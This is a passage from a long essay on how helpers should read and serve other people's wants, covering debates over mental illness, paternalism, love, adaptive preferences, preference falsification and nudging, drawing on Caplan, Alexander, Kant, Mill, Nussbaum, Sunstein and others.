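The rule is demanding. In another case, a friend gives economic reasons for supporting a politician, but you suspect her real motive is xenophobia. Flowerree argues that even strong evidence about people like her would not entitle you to dismiss her stated reasons, since she may be ignorant rather than self-deceived. You may entertain the suspicion, as a therapist tries out hypotheses about a patient, but you should answer her arguments while you do. A helper can follow the same advice with little risk, because asking about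 a suspected motive usually does less damage than acting on the suspicion.

### Caplan and Alexander on mental illness

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks psychiatrists often explain away people's reasons. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) develops the ideas of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Economists explain choices by constraints, which limit what people can do, and preferences, which are what they want. Caplan treats physical illness mainly as a tighter constraint. Someone with flu cannot walk as fast as usual, however he divides his day between walking and resting. Caplan argues that most mental illness consists of unusual preferences. In his view, an alcoholic wants drink more than a career or a stable family, and a person with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) especially dislikes work and likes variety.

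For unclear cases, Caplan proposes checking whether incentives alone can change the behaviour, which he calls the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If an alcoholic would stop drinking at gunpoint, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. If the gun makes no difference, the person very probably couldn't comply.

Caplan cites incentives milder than a threat at gunpoint. Drug users buy less when prices rise, and many heavy users stop for a moderate payment. Some psychiatric hospitals pay patients in tokens that they can exchange for snacks, magazines or passes to the grounds. These schemes have improved hygiene and reduced threats, screaming and delusional talk. Caplan accepts that genuine hallucinations are constraints, since nobody can stop seeing something on demand. But he considers it misleading to describe involuntary treatment as a benefit to the patient, even if it relieves the family.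 In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, he accuses orthodox believers in mental illness of being unable to imagine that people do weird things because they want to.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015) by comparing Alice, who has depression and ADHD, with Bob, an executive who has the flu. This week both go home early, can't concentrate and lie in bed, and both wish they could work. Alexander asks why Alice's trouble should count as a preference and Bob's as a constraint. He adds that about 95 per cent of psychiatric outpatients come voluntarily.

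Caplan argues that drinkers say they want to stop because expressing regret is a good way to avoid punishment. Alexander responds with the example of a man who attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, gets drunk once and then attempts suicide from shame, which would be an enormous effort to keep up a pretence. He also informally told patients with disordered speech that he would be more likely to discharge them if they could produce a coherent sentence. As far as he could tell, they couldn't, so by Caplan's own test they were under a constraint.

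In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan replied that flu reduces ability as well as desire, since he can bench-press less when he is ill. He added that people often wish they had different preferences, but that this doesn't make those preferences diseases. He bet that most gay teenagers would take a pill to become straight, and asked whether that shows they are sick.

Alexander (2020) next challenges the test itself in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, pointing out that a person with shingles could stop scratching at gunpoint, and a person with a migraine could go to a loud party. By the test, shingles is a preference for scratching. To avoid this result, Alexander divides preferences into goals, which people want to have, and urges, which they would rather not have. He supposes that the strongest preference determines what a person does, and he assigns each preference a number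 for its strength. Alice wants to attend her child's wedding (100), but a migraine makes her want to stay in her room (200), so she misses the wedding and is miserable. A threat to shoot her would add a preference of 9,999 for going. She would then go, but that would not show which of the other two preferences was her goal.

The same arithmetic shows how someone might help a drinker whose desire to stay sober (100) is weaker than his urge to drink (200). In Alexander's example, a drug takes 20 off the urge. Joining Alcoholics Anonymous adds 20 to the desire to stay sober, a therapist's exercise adds 10, and his employer's threat to fire him adds 20. Staking $20,000 on staying sober and reading a book about self-control add 20 each. His desire to stay sober is now stronger, at 190 to 180. The numbers are invented, but the example shows a weakness in Caplan's evidence. People with unwelcome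 urges would also respond to prices and tokens, so their response cannot show that they were doing what they wanted before.

Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, rejects the assumption that people always do what they most want. He argues that people also regulate their impulses, and that their ability to do so is limited. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder can resist any one urge to wash her hands. But she may have dozens or hundreds of urges a day for years, and resisting them is unpleasant and uses up attention she needs for planning and solving problems. If he is right, her resisting for a minute with a gun to her head wouldn't show that she could keep resisting for years. His argument has less force against the evidence that drug users respond to payments, because they do so over longer periods.

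In a later post, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander doubts that there is a sharp boundary between preferring not to do something and being unable to do it. He imagines being tired after running five kilometres when a demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another. He runs it, and then one more. Under worse threats he runs another 100 metres, then collapses. It would be strange to say that he merely preferred not to run 7.1 kilometres but was unable to run 7.2. He also suspects that no behaviour could count against Caplan's view. If a psychotic man keeps attacking armed police who have threatened to shoot, Caplan can say that the man preferred to attack and be shot.

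These objections apply to milder incentives as well as to guns, and they mean the test can't establish what people want. They don't answer Caplan's question about gay teenagers. Alexander admits that a gay man in a traditional religious community may regard his desires as unwelcome urges, and that someone of normal weight who longs to be thinner may feel the same about ordinary hunger. Wanting to be rid of a desire is good evidence of a goal, but that goal may itself be an adaptive preference, formed under pressure from other people. Alexander's distinction also gives a psychiatrist no goal to help with when a patient endorses what he is doing and wants to be left alone. But Alexander suggests that some drinkers refuse help because they expect to lose the only thing that lets them forget a trauma and get nothing in return, and a helper can at least ask about that.

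### Two opposite errors

An observer who interprets charitably may find reasons where there are none, and one who takes the objective attitude may explain away reasons that are there. The same behaviour can lead to either error. A man whose housemate never washes up may decide that she doesn't care about clean dishes, when she hates the mess, can't face the kitchen and wishes she were someone who just got on with it. Or he may blame weak willpower when she doesn't care. Getting her started on the dishes would help her in the first case, but in the second she would be washing up only for his sake.

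Mistakes about a person's reasons matter more in a hospital. Alexander once had a patient, held against his will, who screamed at him every day that friends in the government would take away Alexander's medical licence, and later that they would kill him. The patient kept making these threats after Alexander told him they were damaging his chances of release, so they were probably not bargaining, though an observer determined to find a strategy might have seen them that way. After two weeks on antipsychotic drugs, the patient stopped talking about his friends in the government and thanked Alexander for treating him.

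The economist Deirdre McCloskey faced the opposite error. Caplan recounts that psychiatrists who could not understand her wish to live as a woman had her hospitalised twice, briefly and against her will. She had a clear goal, could state it, and later wrote a memoir defending her choice.

What the two of them said afterwards is some of the best evidence of who had understood them. A psychiatrist deciding whether to admit someone doesn't have that evidence yet, and has to consider that treatment may change what the patient says later.

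## Whether a helper should serve people's ends or their good

A helper may know what someone wants and think that getting it would be bad for them. Liam's friend is in this position when he asks her to help with the wedding. She can serve his end or try to do him good in a way he hasn't asked for. Philosophers have long disagreed about which a helper should do.

### Kant on other people's happiness

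Immanuel Kant gave one of the classic answers in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He thought everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and other people's happiness, but no duty to pursue their own happiness or to perfect anyone else.

In *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, Baron and Fahmy explain why Kant thinks we have no duty to promote our own happiness or other people's perfection. People cannot help wanting to be happy, and Kant thinks it makes no sense to oblige someone to want what he wants anyway. He holds that a person's perfection consists in being able to set his own ends by his own understanding of duty. Nobody else can do this for him, so nobody else can have a duty to do it. Friends can still help, but only with ends he already has. A man trying to control his temper can ask his wife to kick him under the table, but she can't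 make the resolution for him.

This argument works better for character than for skills. Plenty of adults speak decent French because a parent made them learn it. But Baron and Fahmy also find in Kant the objection that improving adults in this way treats them as a good parent treats a child, which shows a lack of respect for them as rational beings.

Kant also limits how people may pursue one another's happiness. He denies that a helper benefits someone by forcing a gift on them because it fits the helper's own idea of a happy life: "I can benefit him only in accordance with his concepts of happiness." He makes exceptions for young children and the insane. Baron and Fahmy add that parents may have to promote ends that a child does not yet endorse, such as being able to have a satisfying career, so that she can later set ends of her own.

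For Kant, then, benefiting most adults is nearly the same as assisting them. Baron and Fahmy admit that his idea of happiness is obscure, but they take it to include a person's career, commitments and hobbies, so they think the duty covers help with personal projects as well as relief from dire need. This makes the duty harder to carry out, because a stranger can safely guess that a starving man wants food, but not which of two unfinished novels a writer wants help with.

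Kant lets helpers use their own judgement to decide which of a person's ends to support, but not to give that person new ones. They may refuse to supply things that they don't think will make the person happy, unless the person has a right to them. For example, a woman whose brother wants money for a motorbike may refuse because she expects him to be bored with it by autumn, but she may not force a piano on him instead, even if she believes music makes people happy. Helpers also must not promote immoral ends, or tempt people into acts that will later trouble their consciences.

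### Two views of love

Rules about strangers and gifts may seem not to fit people we love, since we usually care how their lives go and not only whether they get what they ask for. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes love as concern for the beloved's well-being or flourishing. In 2008 Kyla Ebels-Duggan, who works in the Kantian tradition, criticised this as the "benefactor view". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her objection, a benefactor tries to discover what is good for the person he loves and then promotes it, if necessary by thwarting her own efforts. Ebels-Duggan thinks that this is demeaning and that love doesn't demean people. She holds instead that loving someone means sharing her ends.

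Suppose a woman with bad knees decides to run a marathon. A husband who sees himself as her benefactor might pretend to forget to post her entry form. If he shares her end, he posts the form and finds her a physiotherapist, though he can still tell her he thinks the race is a mistake.

The shared-ends view is harder to apply to Liam. He wants to marry, but presumably he also wants to be happy and appreciated, and the marriage may prevent both. A friend who shares all these ends still has to decide which to serve, and she may be tempted to rank them as she would rank her own. A helper who tries to share someone's ends can also misread them. For example, the truck driver who pushed the runner's car over the cliff thought he was taking up the runner's end.

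Defenders of the benefactor view have a good reply to Ebels-Duggan. According to the encyclopedia, promoting someone's well-being normally involves promoting her autonomy. This leaves room for exceptions, and some defenders accept that love can occasionally justify paternalism. We might even think that people define their own well-being partly through their choices, in which case a husband who thwarts his wife's choices fails to promote her good. This second version of the reply answers the objection more fully, but it removes much of the difference between the views, because the benefactor now has to start from his wife's ends too.

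In *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Stern and Watts defend a version of the benefactor view that they find in the Danish thinkers Søren Kierkegaard and K. E. Løgstrup. Løgstrup thought that people constantly have some power over one another's lives, even if only over a passing mood, and that they must use it for the other's good. He did not think this meant doing whatever the other person asks. A helper who only follows instructions avoids an argument and flatters the other person, which is easier than caring for them.

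But Løgstrup also thought that having other people's well-being in our hands does not entitle us to control their will or take away their independence, even for their own sake. When two people disagree about what is good, he advised them to talk, each accepting that they might be wrong. He did not want a passer-by to agonise over whether a stranger having a heart attack would agree that medical help is in his interests, since people agree widely enough about such needs.

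If a husband has failed to talk his wife out of the marathon, Løgstrup would give him little more power than Ebels-Duggan would. The main difference is that Løgstrup would let him decline to help her train if he is convinced the race will damage her knees.

Kierkegaard warned against two mistakes that are easy to confuse. The first is the domineering person's wish for everyone else to become like him. He need not be projecting, since he may know that they are different and want to change them for that reason. The second is to replace the actual person with an imaginary idea of how we think or wish they were. A lover who does this may be projecting. He can sincerely believe that he shares his beloved's ends while serving the ends of someone he has imagined.

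### The man who would go hungry for a monument

Helpers who want to serve other people's ends still have to choose which ones, because they can't help everyone with everything. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues that we don't ordinarily judge people's claims to help by how strongly they want it. His best-known example is a man who would willingly give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. In Scanlon's view, this doesn't mean that the man's claim on other people for help with the monument is as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat.

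The sacrifice someone would make for a project shows how they rank it among their own projects, but not how much their neighbours ought to sacrifice for it. If it did, people could increase what others owed them simply by wanting things more strongly, and those with modest wishes would lose out. Food also has a special place among the things people want, because they need it to pursue almost any end, including building monuments.

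Scanlon calls a standard for comparing such claims subjective if it rests only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He thinks we appear to use objective standards, but he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular. Someone would be arguing in a circle, for example, if they said that hunger is urgent because we have a duty to relieve it, and then that we have the duty because hunger is urgent.

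The example is about how strong the man's claim is, which doesn't change what would assist him. Groceries from a charity would relieve his hunger, but they would help with the monument only if he could trade them for stone. The charity's staff may still turn down his request for marble and offer food instead, much as Kant would allow. They are projecting if they assume he must be grateful for the groceries, but not if they know he would rather have the marble. Scanlon's argument doesn't entitle them to stop him building or to make sure he eats the food.

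### Mill's doubts about interveners

The charity's staff at least have a request to go on, but the public often interferes with people who have asked for nothing. Fahmy, in *Kantian Perspectives*, describes what John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), considered the strongest argument against public interference with conduct that concerns only the person engaged in it. He argued that the public is very likely to be swayed by its own preferences and so to judge badly what is good for someone else. Its interference will then probably fail to do the good meant to justify it.

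In effect, Mill accuses the public of projecting. His argument requires no theory of rights or respect, so even someone who cares only about results must take it seriously. But it depends on how well interveners judge, and some judge well. After thirty years of marriage, a wife may know better than her husband whether he will enjoy the cruise he is about to book. Gerald Dworkin objected that Mill's utilitarian reasoning can establish only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban.

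Mill could reply that a general rule has to be based on what usually happens, and that interveners who feel sure are sometimes wrong. Some experimental evidence supports this worry, since people who control other people's options often seem to follow their own aspirations. But Mill would still have no argument against an intervener who has good evidence about the other person and judges correctly.

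### Objections to paternalism that works

Fahmy has an example of such an intervener. A longtime smoker wants to stop but finds it hard. Her friend knows this and, without telling her, hides, steals and destroys her cigarettes. Suppose the plan works. The friend has not projected a goal onto the smoker, who did want to stop, so anyone who thinks the friend still acted wrongly needs an objection other than Mill's.

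One objection to paternalism comes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whose account Fahmy adapts. Suppose a friend hides a smoker's cigarettes without her agreement. On this account, the friend substitutes her own judgement or agency for the smoker's because she thinks hers is better. Shiffrin argues that this fails to respect a person's capacity to judge, her capacity to act, or her control over matters that are properly hers. Here the friend agrees with the smoker that she should stop, but doubts her willpower and takes over something that was the smoker's own business. If the smoker had accepted an offer to hide her cigarettes, the friend could have hidden them without being paternalistic.

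The political philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism reflects a low opinion of people's abilities. In his view, a state that acts on this opinion treats citizens as if they could not make effective decisions about their own good, and so diminishes their moral status as free and equal citizens. He thinks this counts against a paternalistic policy even when the policy is justified overall.

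Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, isn't persuaded. Everybody makes mistakes, so we can think someone has made one without thinking she lacks the ability to choose. People can also have equal moral status without being equally good at choosing. Someone who is hopeless with money matters as much as someone who is careful with it. Turner does accept that others may think less of someone who appears to need protection, and that this can damage her social standing. A barman who loudly refuses a customer another drink may be right that it would harm him and still humiliate him.

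Turner also notes an objection from several writers, including Sarah Conly, Jason Hanna and David Enoch. If an intervener has good grounds for believing that someone chooses badly, it is hard to see how the content of that belief alone could make acting on it wrong. This is a serious problem for Quong. Shiffrin is better placed to answer it because she also thinks that some decisions belong to a person even if they make them badly.

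Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, shows that a helper can do what someone wants, because that person wants it, and still fail to respect them. Bob is in hospital after a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands the operation, thinks it isn't worth the risk, and refuses. A doctor who operates anyway is clearly a paternalist. But Groll also imagines a doctor who treats Bob's refusal as one component of his good. She weighs it against the benefits of surgery, finds that it tips the balance, and tells him she has decided against the operation because he doesn't want it. Bob is upset because the decision wasn't hers to make.

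Groll distinguishes two ways in which a person's will can settle what a helper does. It is "substantially decisive" if it outweighs everything else in the helper's assessment of what is good for that person. It is "structurally decisive" if it works like an order from someone with the authority to give it, so that the helper sets that assessment aside. The doctor treats Bob's will as substantially decisive when he should treat it as structurally decisive.

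The first way is right for Carl. He needs the same operation and also refuses it, but he is confused about where he is and has never been competent to make such decisions, so someone else has to decide for him. That person should still give weight to Carl's wishes, because forcing treatment on a patient who fights it may do more harm than good, and shaping his own life as far as he can may itself be good for Carl.

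Bob may have grounds for complaint even though he got the outcome he wanted, because he got it only as a result of how the doctor weighed the risks and benefits. If the operation had been a little safer, the same doctor might have gone ahead.

Groll makes a similar complaint about Sabina, who secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts without considering whether he would want her to. Groll thinks her attitude is paternalistic even if Ernest does want this. But Kant thought it best for the rich to give in complete secrecy, so that the people they help don't feel humbled by an obligation. If Sabina asks Ernest first, he will know whom to thank, but if she hides the gift, he can't refuse it. She could avoid both problems by having a third party offer him the money without naming her.

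Groll's last example is harder for the view that paternalism is wrong only when it violates a right to decide. Eleanor owns a company and bans trans fats from the cafeteria for her employees' own good, though they all oppose the ban. Groll expects many people to object, but not if she had imposed the ban to cut the company's health-care costs. Yet it is unclear that employees have any right to decide what a cafeteria serves. According to Turner, Groll ends up attributing the wrong to the intervener's low opinion of other people's judgement, but admits that he finds it mysterious how this could make an act wrong.

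### Soft paternalism

Joel Feinberg defended very little paternalism. He thought that competent adults should be sovereign over their own lives, but he allowed interference with choices that are not substantially voluntary. Mill had already described such a case. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an onlooker may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river.

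Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, reports Feinberg's conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. So if an onlooker holds a man back from a bridge with rotten planks, and the man explains that he knows about them and means to cross anyway, the onlooker has to let go of him.

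How much soft paternalism permits depends on how demanding its test of voluntariness is. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* notes that Feinberg always counts preventing harm from less than voluntary choices as a good reason for a criminal prohibition. If haste or addiction makes a choice less than voluntary, a soft paternalist could find reasons to prohibit a lot.

The same test is open to projection. An observer may decide that a choice isn't voluntary because he cannot imagine making it himself, as the psychiatrists who had Deirdre McCloskey hospitalised perhaps did. Still, a temporary intervention gives him a chance to ask the person about the choice, if he is willing to accept an answer he finds strange.

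### Forcing people towards their own ends

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly argues for interfering much more than Feinberg would, even with adults who know the risks. She relies on research in psychology and behavioural economics, which has found that people reason badly in predictable ways. Informed people therefore often choose means that defeat their own ends, and Conly thinks the law should sometimes force them to choose better means, for example by banning cigarettes. She says she is not trying to impose better ends on anyone and would constrain people only to make them do what they would want to do if fully informed and fully rational.

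This is a strong position, partly because it answers many of the objections. Conly can agree with Mill that legislators shouldn't impose their own tastes. She can tell Quong that legislators need not look down on anybody, because they have the same biases as everyone else but can draft the law when they aren't craving a cigarette. And she asks those who appeal to respect why it is more respectful to stand by while people ruin what they themselves care about.

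Fahmy gives two Kantian answers. The first is that people have authority over the means they choose as well as their ends, because they are moral agents, and moral agents don't have to be perfectly rational. Respect for them rules out help that tries to get around their agency, but it leaves plenty of other ways to help, such as persuading them or offering to help them stop. The second answer is that people develop morally by making their own decisions, including bad ones, and that for Kant this development matters more than happiness.

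The second answer is not very convincing about cigarettes, because a person may learn little from forty years of failing to quit, and an early death ends their moral development. The first is harder to dismiss, but it will persuade only those who think authority over one's own life matters even when people use it badly and lose what they want most. Conly asked whether it should matter that much, and Fahmy's answer relies on a Kantian view of persons that Conly need not share.

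Turner offers some support for Conly's side by arguing that a general law is less likely to stigmatize people than an individual's interference, because it doesn't single anyone out. A friend who goes through a smoker's handbag implies that this smoker is weak-willed, but a ban on cigarettes doesn't imply that about anyone in particular.

A law that singles nobody out cannot take account of what each person wants. A ban on cigarettes corrects the means of a smoker who longs to stop, but it overrides the end of one who knows the risks and would rather smoke. Legislators who assume that every smoker wants a long life more than cigarettes are projecting. If they asked smokers and found that most would welcome the ban, they would have a better case. They would still have to justify frustrating the minority to help the majority, and the claim to serve people's own ends can't justify that by itself.

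### Hanna's general defence

In his book *In Our Best Interest* (2018), Jason Hanna argues that we may intervene in someone's affairs whenever doing so serves her best interest and does not wrong others. On his view, such an intervention may override her ends as well as correct her means of pursuing them, even when her choice is fully voluntary.

This view is attractive partly because it gives a simple account of the man at the bridge. The onlooker may pull him back because falling would be bad for him. If that is a good reason to act while the man doesn't know about the danger, Hanna's opponents have to explain why it stops being one when he learns about the planks. The view also permits less meddling than it might seem to. People hate losing control of their lives, and they learn from running them, so interference often damages the interests it was meant to serve. A defender of Hanna's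 view can therefore accept most of Mill's warnings as advice about when intervening is likely to work.

Shiffrin and Groll would say that the onlooker has to let go because the decision now belongs to the man, whatever happens to him. Hanna's view is plausible when the harm is great and the reason for risking it is slight, but less so when the risk is part of something the person has built a life around, as for a mountaineer. Hanna could say that climbing is good for her too, but he would have to find out what it means to her before he could know how good it is.

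Projection can also affect an intervener who openly puts people's good above their ends. A doctor who operates on Bob knowing that he doesn't want surgery has not mistaken his aim. But she is projecting if she thinks he will be glad to be alive only because she would be glad in his place. If she has evidence that he will be glad, perhaps from how he coped with earlier illnesses, she isn't projecting, though she may still be wrong to operate.

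## When a stated wish may not be the person's own

Kant told helpers to go by the other person's idea of happiness. But someone who has gone without something all her life may have stopped wanting it, and someone who fears punishment may say she wants whatever keeps her out of trouble. A helper who takes either of them at her word may end up serving whoever made her poor or afraid. If he doesn't take her at her word, he needs another way to tell what she wants, and the easiest is to imagine what he would want himself.

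### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis, can't reach them, and declares that they are too green. The political theorist Jon Elster used this fable to criticize utilitarians who judge a society by how far people get what they want. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter that first appeared in 1983, he points out that by this measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster called wants of this kind adaptive preferences.

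For Elster, whether a preference is adaptive depends on how it came about. The fox who can't reach the grapes stops wanting them without deciding to or noticing, and he would probably want them again if the vine sagged. By contrast, a woman who gives up the violin after five years because she has found out how much she dislikes practising has learned something, and she won't want to play again if she gets a new violin.

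The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his remark that a hungry, homeless and sick person can still count as happy if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". An aid worker who helped people according to how dissatisfied they were would therefore give the most to those who had learned to expect the most.

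In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage and thought of abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay and never complained. In a village in Andhra Pradesh without reliable clean water, severely malnourished women did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme encouraged them to look at their lives differently. They then began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

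Nussbaum doesn't think adaptation is always bad. Children get over wanting to fly like birds, and she herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. So she needs more than Elster's account of how preferences adapt to say which adapted preferences should worry us. She relies on a list of central capabilities, things she thinks every person should be able to do or be. She wants people to have these opportunities, but not to be made to use them. A government that follows her advice and raises Jayamma's pay to match the men's can justify the raise on the grounds that the old wage was unjust, without claiming that Jayamma wanted it all along.

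Some of Nussbaum's critics deny that such women preferred what they had. On their reading, Jayamma put up with low pay because she saw no way to change it. If she would take equal pay as soon as someone offered it, she still wants it and has only lost hope of getting it, so someone who gets her the raise is helping her with something she wants. If she has come to believe that women deserve less, someone who gets her the raise may still do her good, but is not yet helping her with anything she wants.

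### Women who bargain

A woman may also still have her own goals and be pursuing them in a way that an outsider doesn't recognise. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, objects to two imaginary figures that recur in Western discussions of women elsewhere: the "prisoner of patriarchy", who suffers restrictions entirely against her will, and the "dupe of patriarchy", who fully accepts the restrictions and imposes them on herself. Narayan thinks that most women are neither, and that those who follow restrictive customs are often bargaining with their circumstances for reasons of their own.

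One of Narayan's examples is a community of Sufi women in Old Delhi who veil in public. They complain that the veil is uncomfortable, but they also value the respect and standing that come with it. Narayan compares their choice to taking a bundle that they lack the power to untie, even though they want only some of its contents.

An outsider who persuades such a woman to unveil may deprive her of the respect she gains by veiling. He would do better to ask which parts of the bargain she would drop if she could. The bargain may still be unfair, because even someone who bargains shrewdly can get a bad deal when the other side has all the power. In that case, a helper should try to change the terms.

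### Khader's test for intervening

The philosopher Serene Khader tried to say when an outsider may suspect adaptation at all. In her definition, which Robeyns quotes in the LibreTexts chapter, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- She formed it under conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
- We do not think she would have formed it under better conditions.

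Khader deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague and basic, because people from different cultures agree more about the basics. The third condition is the riskiest, because "we" have to imagine the woman in a life she never had, and we can easily project our own tastes onto that life.

Khader lists three mistakes that outsiders tend to make. They blame a woman's psychology when the problem is a lack of options. They overlook that she is giving up one good to protect another. Or they fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to another culture or class. Outsiders could make all three mistakes about Narayan's veiled women.

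Khader says that an outsider who is still suspicious of a preference must talk with the people concerned to learn how it affects their lives before trying to change anything. If he still has good reasons for concern, he looks for a strategy for change together with them. This gives them a chance to tell him that he has misread them, which he would never hear if he applied the three conditions without talking to them.

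How often adaptation happens is uncertain. Tania Burchardt analysed a study of people born in Britain in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education did so. She concluded that this was unjust, and it may well be. But a teenager who leaves school because her family needs her wages has made a trade-off rather than lowered her aspirations. David Clark, reviewing research on developing countries, found only limited support for the adaptation argument.

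### Preferences under threat

Some people misrepresent what they want because of how they expect others to treat them if they are honest. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification.

Kuran used a simple model to show how badly this can mislead an observer. Suppose ten people privately dislike their government, but most will say so only once enough of the group have spoken. One speaks regardless. Two are waiting for 20 per cent of the group, and the other seven for 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. Only the first person speaks, so the government appears to have one opponent in ten. Now suppose that one of the two waiting for 20 per cent becomes slightly braver and will speak at 10. She joins the first, which brings in the next, and so on until nine have spoken, although nobody has changed their mind about the government.

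People who falsify their preferences in Kuran's sense still know what they want. In 2025 the writer Ben Hoffman argued that threats can also make people internalize the preference demanded of them. He called this preference inversion. Some signs of desire are hard to fake or suppress, so the safest way to look as if you don't want something may be to stop wanting it. His main example is sexual shame. Some women who learned as girls in conservative Christian communities that sex is dirty find sex difficult after they marry, even though their community then approves of it.

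This is a good example, because a woman who had merely accepted sensible advice about waiting for marriage shouldn't have that trouble. Hoffman's other evidence is weaker. He cites subordinate male chimpanzees that covered their erections with a hand when a dominant male appeared. Those chimpanzees were hiding a desire, as Kuran's citizens do, and there is no sign that they had lost it.

Readers objected in the comments that pressure can also teach people something. One had decided to eat as many sweets as he liked and found that he no longer cared for them, except in small amounts or during long exercise. He thought society had been wiser than the child, and that what Hoffman called an intrinsic preference was often just a shallow one. Another reader denied that one layer of a person's desires is generally the correct one.

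Hoffman accepted that not all restrictive pressure inverts people's preferences. He suggested asking whether a pressure helps people achieve their other goals or leaves them in lasting conflict with themselves, and whether the system depends on hypocrisy. A sect that condemns all sex, for instance, needs most members to disobey if it is to produce future generations. He also came to prefer a definition based on what people would stably want, on reflection, without coercion. His critic replied that nobody lives without any pressure, so someone has to decide which pressures to exclude. The gay teenagers whom Caplan expected to take a pill to become straight are an example. An observer who thinks their community is right will count its influence as education rather than coercion.

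### Better off as judged by themselves

Economists disagree about similar corrections in less dramatic cases. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend "nudges", such as reminders and default options, which steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains this standard with three kinds of case.

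In the easiest cases, people already know what they want. Luke intends to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Sunstein calls this sort of nudge "means paternalism" and compares it to a satellite navigation device, which lets drivers choose the destination and corrects only their route.

Other people struggle with self-control. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't, until the government puts pictures of diseased smokers on the packets. He then quits and is glad. Sunstein thinks such struggles are common. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had some issue of self-control.

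The economist Robert Sugden was unimpressed by this figure because the question covered every area of life and any issue "large or small". It also opened by telling respondents that many people believe they have a self-control issue, which he considers a nudge in itself. He would rather count how many people choose to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people locked about 3,000 accounts a week using a "panic button". Even if a different person locked each account, that is under 6 per cent of users in a year. But this count may be too low, because gamblers with poor self-control may also fail to press the button.

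The standard may not give a single answer when people have no settled preference beforehand. In Sunstein's example, Mary's health insurance defaults to a cheap Bronze plan, which she likes and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world it defaults to an expensive Gold plan, and she likes that just as much. Either default makes her better off as judged by herself, so her judgement can't decide between them, though it still rules out any plan she would dislike. Sunstein concludes that whoever sets the default has to look directly at her welfare.

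### The inner rational agent

We could try to break the tie by asking what Mary would choose if she were thinking perfectly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, find this idea in much of the economics of nudging. Economists who use it treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues object that these economists are in effect picturing a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe such an agent exists.

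In an experiment on coffee mugs, some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others first received the mug and then said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the gap looks irrational. But we can't tell from the gap whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Even perfect reasoning might not determine what a person prefers. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has all recorded knowledge and perfect intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't make one option better all things considered, he breaks no rule of reasoning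 by taking whichever is in front. In that case, the cafeteria manager can't learn from SuperReasoner what Joe "really" prefers.

A defender might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflection evolved later and mostly supports the older processes, so we can't assume it would produce consistent preferences by itself.

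The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose views they criticise, answered that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets every binge. We can tell from this that she would rather not binge. His answer seems right, but it relies on her own concern and regret as the standard for correcting her preferences. The students with the mugs had no such regrets, and they could have become consistent by valuing a mug at $3.12, $7.12 or any price in between.

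### Whose standard corrects the mistake

The statistician Leonard Savage once corrected himself. He considered two pairs of gambles:

| | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Pair B | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

When Leonard Savage considered Maurice Allais's two pairs of gambles, he, like many people, preferred the first gamble in pair A and the second in pair B. Together, these choices contradict Savage's own theory of rational choice. After thinking it over, he switched to the first gamble in pair B and felt that he had corrected an error. He was judging his choices by a theory he already accepted. An adviser who made the same change for a client who had never heard of the theory would be applying her own standard.

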